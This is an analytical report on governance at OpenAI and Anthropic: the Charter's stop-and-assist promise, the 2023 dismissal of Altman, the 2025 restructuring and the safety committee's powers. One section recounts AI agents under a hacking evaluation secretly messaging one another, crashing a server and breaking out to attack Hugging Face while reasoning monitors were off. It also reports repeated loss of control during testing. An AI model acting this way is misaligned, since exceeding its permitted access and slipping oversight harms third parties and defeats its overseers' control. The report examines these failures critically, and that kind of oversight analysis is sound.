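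OpenAI has treated Anthropic as an ordinary competitor. In late 2022 it heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and Altman ordered staff to speed up a competing product, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*. ChatGPT came out two weeks later. The promise did not apply because Anthropic's chatbot was not AGI. The two companies discussed a merger in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever testified that Anthropic was initially excited about the idea, according to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. The talks arose from OpenAI's leadership crisis and did not lead to a merger.

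### Whether a rival already qualifies

In March 2026 a blog post argued that OpenAI should now keep its promise to stop competing. According to daily.dev's summary, *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race*, the post based this on Altman's predictions for AGI, which had come down to about two years, and on public leaderboards, where OpenAI's main models ranked below Anthropic's and Google's. The New Yorker similarly suggested that Altman's June 2025 statement that "the takeoff has started" was arguably the moment when, under the Charter, OpenAI might stop competing and start working with others.

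There are several good replies. Leaderboards measure how models perform on today's tests, which is weak evidence about who will build AGI. The lead has passed between laboratories repeatedly since 2023, so a promise tied to it could have made OpenAI change sides more than once. A prediction that somebody will build AGI within two years does not identify which laboratory will. If the chance of somebody doing so were 80% and four laboratories were equally likely to be first, each would have a 20% chance.

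OpenAI could also say that it expects to be first itself. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing on the GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", as Tech Trenches noted, citing Axios. Altman had recently said he expected to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year, according to Not For Private Gain. If OpenAI is right, no rival will have reached AGI before it. But any company with enough confidence in itself could say the same, and this reasoning weakens the promise most when competition is most intense.

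The blog post shows that the two-year part is no longer remote by Altman's own predictions, though not that a particular rival meets the conditions. This makes the missing definitions a practical problem. On the site Metaculus, 27 forecasters put the chance that OpenAI would invoke the promise at 1% before 2026 and 12% before 2031, according to figures shown beside a related question by jleibowich and will_aldred (2023).

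### Six versions of the mission

OpenAI's tax filings show how its description of its own role has changed. The texts that Gioino reprints fall into six versions.

| Tax years | Stated aim | Wording on safety | Free of the need for financial return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity as a whole, and share plans openly | Help the world build safe AI | Yes |
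| 2018–2019 | The same, without the sentence on openness | Unchanged | Yes |
| 2020 | The same, with "as a whole" removed | Unchanged | Yes |
| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity | Develop and responsibly deploy safe AI | Yes |
| 2022–2023 | Build general-purpose AI that "safely" benefits humanity | Unchanged, apart from the added "safely" | Yes |
| 2024 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | None | No longer mentioned |

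The disappearance of "safely" drew most of the attention. Gioino writes that every earlier filing contained the word, but in the filing texts she gives, it appears only from 2022. The filings before then all mention safe AI. The 2024 version closely matches the mission sentence in the Charter, so OpenAI had been using that wording elsewhere for years. But the Charter immediately follows that sentence with a commitment to build "safe and beneficial AGI", and the filing includes no such commitment.

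The change in 2021 matters more for the stop-and-assist commitment. Until then OpenAI aimed to help the world build safe AI, which it could do by assisting another developer. From 2021 it aimed to build and deploy the technology itself. The 2024 wording again allows for another developer to build it, but drops the statement that OpenAI does not need to make a financial return.

### The April 2026 principles

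On 26 April 2026, Altman published five principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He wants general AI in as many hands as possible and thinks AI laboratories should not make the key decisions about AI alone. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* notes that OpenAI reserves the right to change course under the adaptability principle.

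The stop-and-assist commitment is missing. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. This is a prediction that specifies no trigger and does not commit OpenAI to stop competing. Six weeks later, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) called for an international organization that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary. A slowdown that binds every laboratory would be more effective than one company's withdrawal, and would put OpenAI at less of a disadvantage to its rivals. But it requires other countries and companies to agree, whereas OpenAI could keep its 2018 promise without their agreement.

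OpenAI did not delete the Charter's promise when it published its new principles, although some press accounts treated them as a replacement for the Charter. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, compared the two texts under a heading that said OpenAI would no longer step aside. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported that Altman was rewriting the company's principles. Both were right that the emphasis had changed. Altman's text does not mention the Charter, but the Charter was still on OpenAI's website, promise included, on 16 August. The promise also remained in place after OpenAI and Microsoft changed their contract on 27 April. They dropped what Willison calls a "weird clause", which would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

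### What OpenAI still owes

OpenAI cannot simply take the Charter down, because the California Attorney General obtained a commitment that the public benefit corporation will publish it as a description of the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. The Delaware Department of Justice goes a little further, saying that the company's mission will include using those principles.

Neither agreement states the promise explicitly, and the California list of changes that require 21 days' notice omits edits to the Charter. OpenAI might argue that it can revise the Charter as long as it keeps publishing the text. The attorney general could answer that the memorandum refers to the Charter as it read when both parties signed, and could take the dispute to a court in San Francisco.

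In its public policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI described its work as "guided by five core principles", referring to Altman's principles rather than the Charter's. Only the Charter commits OpenAI to stop competing if a rival qualifies for help, so the two lists can coexist until that happens.

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found that the promise was still posted but that OpenAI had given little public sign of how it regards it. OpenAI had not explained who would decide whether a rival qualified, or what help it would give the rival. The group asked OpenAI to use its first annual report on the mission, due around the end of October, to confirm that it remains committed to the promise and to describe what it has done to prepare.

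## The OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive in November 2023

To keep the Charter's promise, OpenAI's board might have to overrule executives, staff and investors who would all lose money as a result. In November 2023 the board took a smaller step, which was clearly within its legal authority, and dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Four days later it agreed to reinstate him, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

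### What the board could lawfully do

At the time, OpenAI consisted of a nonprofit and a for-profit company that the nonprofit's board controlled. The company employed the staff and took investors' money, but had to put the Charter ahead of profit. According to OpenAI's announcement of this structure (2019), all investors and employees signed agreements accepting that priority, even if it cost them their entire stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial interest in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

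Aestas, LLC (2023), a company that pooled investors' stakes in OpenAI, warned its members in April 2023 that it "may never make a profit" and could spend all its cash on research without owing them anything. Fried and Reiter conclude that OpenAI's directors had no duty to protect investors. Microsoft owned 49% of the for-profit and had committed up to $13 billion, but it could not appoint or remove directors, who chose one another.

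The board had six members on the morning of 17 November. Altman, board chair Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever ran the company. The other three came from outside it: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. A dismissal needed a majority of four votes, so if Altman and Brockman were certain to vote against it, all the others had to support it.

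### The four days

At noon on Friday 17 November, the other directors except Brockman told Altman on a video call that he was fired. OpenAI (2023) publicly gave one reason, that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The board named the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, as interim chief executive and predicted a "seamless transition". It also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay at the company. He resigned that day. Microsoft learned of the decision only moments before the public did.

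Over the weekend Microsoft, the investment firm Thrive Capital and OpenAI's own senior managers pressed the board to reverse its decision. According to Fried and Reiter, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die, and one director answered that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". This was a defensible reading of the legal documents, but it had no hope of persuading about 770 people whose jobs and shares depended on the company.

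On Sunday 19 November the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. It also offered to hire everyone else at OpenAI, according to a letter from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen to California's attorney general. The South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that Microsoft had also signalled it would not oppose Altman's return to OpenAI. Microsoft therefore stood to keep access to the team however the dispute ended.

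The staff letter appeared on Monday 20 November. Tech Monitor counted 505 signatures early on, and by the end of the day 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes the letter as calling the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and warning that the signatories "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier.

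The three outside directors still held three of the four remaining seats. No court had ruled against them and no investor could remove them, but on 21 November they agreed to rehire Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman did not rejoin the board until March 2024.

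### What the outside review found

In December 2023, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published the following March, WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion and that its public statement had accurately given its reasons. The firm also found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances.

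WilmerHale also found that the directors had rushed the dismissal. They had not warned the people whose support they needed, completed a full inquiry, or let Altman answer their concerns. They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company. The firm found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

That last phrase does not show that the board was wrong to dismiss Altman, because a board can dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts without first proving that it has to. The summary also does not state whether Altman had misled the directors. OpenAI never published the full report, as OODA Loop (2024) noted, and the committee that commissioned it was part of the board that took over from the directors under review. *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman* (Techlife News, 2024) reports that when the summary came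 out, Toner and McCauley repeated what they had told the investigators, that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

### What witnesses said under oath

At the Musk v. Altman trial in 2026, Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" and had prepared a document on it at the board's request. The document was 52 pages long, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He had also talked with Murati "for a long time" about removing Altman.

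Murati complained that Altman told one person one thing and the next person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). For example, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. This was incorrect. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury* that when a lawyer asked Murati whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no".

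Altman rejected these accounts. He spoke of "misunderstandings" and testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He called his removal an "incredible betrayal" and complained that the directors had offered little justification for it, Quartz (2026) reported. The jury decided the case on whether the suit met the filing deadline, so it did not have to decide which side's account was right.

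The board distrusted Altman, and senior colleagues had encouraged that distrust. Whether he deliberately deceived them is still disputed. Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley all testified that he had lied to, misled or deceived them. Three of the four had voted to dismiss him and so had a decision to defend, and Sutskever and Murati now run competing companies. But Sutskever held about $7 billion in OpenAI stock when he testified, which gave him a strong financial reason not to damage the company.

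The role of safety is also disputed. Fried and Reiter, relying mainly on press reports, think the directors acted at least partly because they believed the safety mission demanded it, whereas WilmerHale found that they did not act out of concern about product safety. Murati's example suggests that the two accounts conflict less than they appear to. A director who learns that the chief executive gave a false account of a safety review may lose trust in him without believing that the model is dangerous. But the incident could help explain the vote only if the directors knew about it by then.

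### Why legal authority was not enough

The board had the power to dismiss its chief executive but could not stop the 747 employees who threatened to resign from leaving. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes the reversal of the dismissal to Microsoft, which was both an investor and a supplier, and to what it calls an "irreplaceable labor force".

Staff rarely leave a company all at once, because each person who resigns alone gives up colleagues, projects and shares. Microsoft's offer removed most of that loss. An engineer could expect to join the same team, under the same leader, at a company with plenty of computing power. Many employees also had a financial reason to want Altman to stay. As Public Citizen pointed out, his departure jeopardized a planned sale that would let them turn their OpenAI shares into cash. The group accepts that staff also valued his leadership. Either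 motive could lead an employee to sign the letter, so the signatures cannot show how much each one counted.

Microsoft had leverage without needing to win any legal argument, because it supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained and ran its models and had rights to use the technology. The board could disregard Microsoft's wishes as a shareholder, but OpenAI could not easily have replaced Microsoft's data centres or money. The merger talks with Anthropic suggest that the directors looked for another solution. Reuters reported that under the proposal, Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership.

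The directors' silence made both problems worse. They published only one sentence of explanation, although they had a 52-page document. They may have had good reasons, such as the risk of a lawsuit or a wish to protect executives who had complained in confidence. But employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation without examples, and the executives best placed to support the accusation soon signed the letter against the board. Toner said in a deposition that Murati was watching which way the wind blew without realizing that she decided it, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg report.

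More openness from the board might have divided the staff, but it probably would not have won over Microsoft, which had a large investment to protect regardless of what Altman had told the directors.

### Whether the board deserved to lose

Murati, whom the board replaced while she was trying to bring Altman back, sees the episode very differently. She said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly. On this view, the staff saved the company from four directors who had misjudged it. There was no quicker legal remedy. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) saw no apparent conflict of interest that would have put the directors in breach of their duty of loyalty, unless they had acted mainly to entrench themselves. Carelessness would also have been hard to challenge in time, because a lawsuit takes months and OpenAI had only days.

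Fried and Reiter argue that the directors nearly wiped out the value of investors' stakes and also damaged their own cause, because Altman stayed while the more safety-minded leaders, including Sutskever and Murati, eventually left. They doubt that directors answerable to people with money at risk would have caused such a crisis. Their argument about investors is convincing, but the one about safety is weaker because Sutskever and Murati both signed the letter demanding Altman's return and did not leave until 2024. Their reasons for leaving may have had little to do with the failed dismissal.

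WilmerHale's findings are good evidence that the board handled the dismissal badly, but it is much harder to show that the outcome was a healthy check on the board's power. If Altman had not misled the directors, the staff corrected a serious mistake. If he had, employees and an investor with a great deal of money at stake restored an executive whom the directors could not rely on, and the directors lost their seats for objecting. The letter's signers could not have known from the board's one-sentence explanation whether Altman had misled the directors.

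It is unclear whether the same pressure would ever work in favour of caution. In 2023, nearly all the staff acted together to protect a leader and a valuable company. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", and the three accused it of putting corporate interests before safety, according to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). A company can easily replace three people, so staff can restrain it only when enough of them agree. Their shares give them a reason to agree more readily about threats to the company's value than about threats to the public.

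### If AI did most of the work

The staff had so much power because OpenAI could not operate without them. If AI had done 90% of the company's work and 97% of the employees had left, the company would have lost just under 10% of its labour. That could still have been crippling if those employees had been doing work that only people could do, such as approving experiments or repairing equipment. But the board might have needed to keep or replace only a few dozen specialists, rather than win back 747 people.

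Microsoft's offer would also have much less force. In 2023, Microsoft could have acquired a large part of OpenAI's ability by hiring its employees. If most of that ability were in the models, which departing employees could not lawfully take with them, a competitor would gain much less from hiring them.

The supplier of computing power would become more important, because a workforce of AI systems stops when its computers do. In 2023 Microsoft's leverage depended on hundreds of OpenAI employees being willing to join it. A future supplier could threaten to shut down the entire workforce without anyone else's cooperation, although its contracts might forbid this. Investors would have leverage while the company needed their money to buy more computers, but they would have less if its AI earned enough to pay for them.

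Directors in this position would have fewer people to persuade, but they would need practical control over the AI. If the chief executive held the passwords and the AI followed his instructions, the board could formally dismiss him and he could still direct the work, without needing the staff's support. If the board held that control, a dismissal would take effect at once, even if it was hasty or mistaken, and the staff could no longer reverse it by threatening to leave.

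## OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and its first year

The nonprofit whose directors dismissed Altman in 2023 had full legal control over OpenAI's business. Less than a year later, OpenAI was planning to end that control. In December 2024 it proposed a new public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science, and would have no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder.

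Before OpenAI could restructure, it had to satisfy two attorneys general. Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. Rob Bonta of California, where OpenAI holds its charitable assets, ran his own investigation. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned him to protect those assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI complained of "serious misconceptions" about its plans. By then it had announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. It completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, the day after the date on its memorandum with Bonta.

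Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with the old structure and the first proposal. On control, the differences are as follows:

| | 2019 to 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Full management control | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints the directors and approves safety and security decisions |
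| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No special right |
| Oversight by attorneys general | Through the nonprofit's control | Almost none | Through the nonprofit's remaining powers and a list of commitments |

The third row matters most for an organization that might build AGI first. OpenAI had promised that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI. The nonprofit could therefore have decided not to sell AGI at all. It has now lost that right, though the events of 2023 suggest the nonprofit would have struggled to use it against the wishes of staff and investors.

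Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the outcome "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today" in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). Not For Private Gain thinks the new structure is still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but much better than the first proposal. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described the restructuring as potentially the largest theft in human history, mainly because the nonprofit had given up so much of its claim on future profits. The attorneys general clearly improved the plan, but whether they preserved enough control depends on a handful of clauses and on how the directors use them.

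### Who owns the company and who appoints its board

OpenAI's two main organizations are now the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business that trains the models and sells access to them. After the restructuring, the Foundation held about 26% of the PBC's ordinary stock, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held about 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

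The Foundation controls the PBC through a separate class of stock, called Class N. As long as the Foundation holds this stock, its board alone can appoint the PBC's directors. The board can also remove them. According to Not For Private Gain, a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove a director too, although the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the PBC's board in any 12 months.

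Suppose each ordinary share has one vote on removing directors, and the Foundation votes against removal. The other shareholders hold 74% of all shares and would need 66.7%, so about nine-tenths of their shares would have to be voted in favour. Microsoft could block the removal by siding with the Foundation. If the investors succeeded, they could remove three of nine directors in a year, but the Foundation would choose the replacements. So investors can punish directors they consider too devoted to the mission, but cannot install their own. This is much less power than stockholders have in an ordinary company, though a director who wants to stay on the board may still take it seriously.

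The PBC also needs the Foundation's written consent to change several of its rules. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, these include its mission statement and corporate governance guidelines. It needs the same consent to sell itself or its main assets, to issue more Class N stock, or to create most other kinds of stock with a vote on directors. The Foundation can give up its Class N stock if its board decides to.

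The attorneys general have less power over such changes. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice of a change to the PBC's mission, a change of control, or a material cut in the Foundation's Class N rights. Bonta can then hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the plan. The memorandum does not give him an explicit veto, so if he objected he would have to persuade the Foundation's directors or go to court. Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent, which gives him some security against OpenAI abandoning the agreement.

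### Safety decisions without regard to profit

The PBC's directors usually balance different interests, but on safety and security issues its certificate of incorporation allows them to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest".

Suppose that tests show a new model might help amateurs make a biological weapon, and that three more months of work on safeguards would cost $2 billion in lost sales. Directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh the lost sales against the risk, but OpenAI's directors have to disregard the lost sales.

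But the directors could still consider revenue as a means to the mission. The Charter commits OpenAI to stay at the cutting edge of AI, which is expensive, and a director could sincerely argue that losing revenue would let a less careful rival get ahead. Taylor's announcement supports this argument, because he writes that the Foundation's stake, and so its money for charity, grows as the company succeeds. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation another reason to prefer speed. A court would find it hard to tell a director who wanted revenue for the mission from one who wanted it for the shareholders.

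The rule also does not specify what counts as a safety or security issue. Releasing a dangerous model must count, but a military contract or a campaign against a safety law might not, even though either could affect the public as much.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board, can apply the rule to particular models. A contract gives it what the memorandum calls "an effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security actions. The SSC can require safeguards or halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot be a director of the PBC but can attend all its board meetings. The other members can serve on both boards.

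Formally, the SSC is in a strong position. It can stop a release without proving that the company broke a rule, and the executives it overrules cannot dismiss it. But outsiders cannot easily check how far its authority extends, because neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's powers is public.

### Nine directors on both boards

The Foundation's power to appoint and remove the PBC's directors protects the mission only if the two boards can disagree. At first, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the PBC's board. The restructuring agreements gave OpenAI a year to add a second such director.

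In July 2026 OpenAI added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former OpenAI employee, only to the Foundation's board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, gives OpenAI credit only for doing the bare minimum "at the last minute". That is a little unfair, since the deadline was about six weeks away. Christiano's expertise also makes him a more useful addition than OpenAI was required to make.

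The balance of votes has barely changed, though. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the PBC's board. To remove one of them, Kolter and Christiano, the other two, would need at least four of the nine to vote with them for a majority. Directors who approved a risky decision at the PBC would be judging their own decision at the Foundation.

One argument for shared directors is that they know the business, while two separate boards could get into a dispute that paralysed the company during an emergency. The PBC and the Foundation also have the same mission, so the directors' duties should not conflict on safety matters. On everything else, the directors owe one duty to investors and the public together and another to the mission alone. The memorandum's remedy is annual training on the difference, given by the PBC's own compliance officer and outside lawyers, which may help directors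 notice a conflict but does not remove it.

Some directors have outside interests as well. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman, Brockman and board member Adam D'Angelo held shares in the chip company Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it, about two months after the memorandum. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. Not For Private Gain notes that Vélez and Vince run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

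The *OpenAI Report Card* calls the pattern self-dealing. The shareholdings alone do not prove that, because a director can declare an interest and stay out of the decision. But OpenAI has not published the details of its conflict-of-interest policy, so outsiders cannot tell which directors stayed out of which decisions. The memorandum requires most of the PBC's directors to be independent and lets the PBC's board decide who qualifies. Altman is the only director who works for the company, so OpenAI can meet a narrow reading of the requirement fairly easily.

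### The safety committee's record

Most of what the public knows about the SSC comes from *Musk v. Altman*, which forced OpenAI's directors to answer questions under oath about the company's new structure. Musk lost because he sued too late, so the trial did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders could lawfully turn a charity's project into a business for investors, and the new structure stayed in place.

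Kolter testified on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model. On many other occasions, he said, it had asked for more information before its final review, which had also delayed a release. He said the company had not resisted. The testimony shows that the committee has used its power and that OpenAI complied. The lack of resistance could mean that the company respects the committee or that the committee asks for little. It is unclear how serious the disagreements were, because OpenAI has not disclosed which models were involved, when the delays happened or how long they lasted.

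Taylor's testimony was less reassuring. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he answered that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was right that the Foundation does not need its own research laboratory, but he left out its second job under the restructuring agreements, which is to supervise the PBC.

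The Foundation seems to have few people to do this job. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that anyone worked full-time overseeing the PBC, and the Foundation had no chief executive. The SSC's members are part-time directors who have to judge some of the most complicated software ever built. If OpenAI's safety staff prepare their briefing papers, the directors depend on the people whose work they are supposed to check.

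The Foundation could fix a shortage of oversight staff without asking investors. The PBC must provide, free of charge, the staff, technology and other resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two cannot agree. A shortage would therefore be largely the Foundation's own responsibility, and nine of the directors who could demand more from the PBC also help run it.

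Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) announced that EyesOnOpenAI, an alliance of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organizations, had written to Bonta asking him to revisit the deal in light of evidence from the trial. Two months later, OpenAI's agents gave him a more urgent reason to do so.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in what it believed was a closed environment. Not For Private Gain pieced together what people at the company knew and decided:

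| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 12 May | Agents that should have been isolated from one another exchange messages on an improvised board. A team at OpenAI notices during May but does not understand what it means. |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders link suspicious activity to the evaluation and advise that stopping it "was not required". |
| 4 July | The agents crash an internal server, which staff then repair. |
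| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the hacking evaluations. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses that somebody has attacked it. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |

On this account, employees made the important decisions before the attack, and it is not known whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier warnings. If nobody did, the committee could not use its power to require safeguards when it was most needed. If the committee did know, it let the tests continue and shares responsibility for the outcome. OpenAI has said only that the SSC would oversee the investigation afterwards.

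The incident also exposed a weakness in relying on a power to stop releases, because the models attacked Hugging Face before OpenAI had released them. The SSC's authority also covers how OpenAI develops models, so it could presumably have required better monitoring of the tests. But while the committee reviews releases, engineers may decide to restart an evaluation without the committee ever hearing about it. OpenAI has acknowledged that the automated monitors it uses to read its models' reasoning were not running on these evaluations.

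OpenAI's internal rules did little to close this gap. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company decides whether a model is safe, applies to models in internal use. It has an internal Safety Advisory Group judge how dangerous a model is and whether the safeguards are good enough. But OpenAI had not updated it since April 2025, before the restructuring, and it does not mention the SSC's power to halt a release. In May 2026 OpenAI published a narrower set of rules to comply with Californian and European law. Breaking those rules can bring penalties in California, but they mostly cover models that outsiders can use, so legal protection was weakest at the stage when the agents escaped.

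Not For Private Gain lists OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that only the mission may count in safety decisions. The evidence for this is weak, because the rule restricts directors' reasons for acting, and a company can make careless decisions without anyone thinking about the share price. The incident is much better evidence that the board's oversight did not reach the engineers running the tests.

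OpenAI changed course afterwards. In August it slowed some of its training, promised new safeguards and said it would update the Preparedness Framework. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. In November it gave four outside research groups access to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, as it explained in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The SSC has lacked expert advice from people who do not work for the PBC, and the assessors could provide it. But the programme is voluntary, and the restructuring agreements do not oblige OpenAI to continue it.

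### California goes to court

In October 2025, Bonta said in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions he had won ensured "safety will be prioritized". On 16 November 2026, he sued both the Foundation and the PBC in San Francisco. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames the Hugging Face attack on a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

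According to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also said it had engaged constructively with his office. The first point is partly fair, because models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained access to other organizations' systems without permission. However, Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious in scope, sophistication and impact. OpenAI also missed two months of warnings, so the fact that other laboratories share the problem is a weak defence.

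The claims on the front of the complaint are unfair competition and public nuisance. Neither depends on the restructuring agreements, and Bonta could bring both against a laboratory with no nonprofit above it. The choice makes practical sense because a nuisance claim depends on the danger to the public, while showing that directors broke the mission-only rule would require evidence of what they considered when they made a decision. But if ordinary law is easier to use, the special rules he negotiated may add less to his power than they seemed to in 2025.

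The rules say that the PBC's senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's board must be available twice a year, so that the state receives "timely information" about OpenAI's operations. But the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI has not yet answered these allegations in court. If they are true, the regular meetings did not give the state the information it needed, and Bonta had to use powers he already had.

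The public is supposed to learn more from the PBC's annual report on its mission, but the first report had not yet appeared as of September 2026. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain in the report when the SSC had exercised its authority, what staff and money the committee had, and how the company had informed it of the incidents before the attack. The agreements do not require the report to cover any of this, so OpenAI could meet the obligation by writing only about new medicines and free software.

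### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI has begun the paperwork to sell its shares to the public, at a valuation that could reach $1 trillion. A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because the Class N stock carries the right to appoint directors regardless of who owns the ordinary shares. Bracy and Aguilar (2026), both of EyesOnOpenAI, point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still control the board.

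That is true of appointments, but if the Foundation sold shares to pay for its charitable work, other shareholders could more easily remove the directors it appoints. On the earlier assumption of one vote per share, Microsoft would now need the support of about 84% of the shares held by employees and other investors to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes. If the Foundation had sold all its shares, Microsoft would need only about 54% of the shares held by others. The limit of a third of the board each year would still apply, and the Foundation would still name the replacements.

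Investors have the opposite worry, that they would be buying shares in a company whose controlling body must put the mission first and might have no money at stake. Fried and Reiter criticize a similar arrangement. Investors would most likely press for weaker rules before they buy. The Foundation would have to consent to any cut in its Class N rights, but most of its directors also sit on the board of the company that wants to raise the money.

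A listing would also let more shareholders sue over the balance between profit and public benefit. At a valuation of $1 trillion, the stock needed to sue would fall from $20 billion to $2 million. Some of those shareholders might accuse the directors of neglecting the mission, but most people who buy $2 million of stock want to make money.

The SSC's position is harder to predict because its approval right depends on an unpublished contract. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to confirm that the contract will survive a listing. The listing might require OpenAI to disclose the contract, since publicly traded American companies normally have to describe their main risks and file their important contracts. Bracy and Aguilar have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal stock market regulator, to hold OpenAI to full disclosure. They fear the commission will not do so, because it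 has proposed requiring less disclosure from the most highly valued companies.

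## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its stock market listing

Anthropic reached the stock market before OpenAI. Its sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each closed on 20 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Investors paid almost $94 billion, but the power to choose most of Anthropic's directors belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company.

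The trust does roughly the same job as the OpenAI Foundation. But the Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI's business, a stake that gains value as the business does, while the trust holds a single share that pays nothing. The trustees therefore have no financial reason to favor a hurried release. They also lack a large fund for investigating one, so they depend on Anthropic for information and resources.

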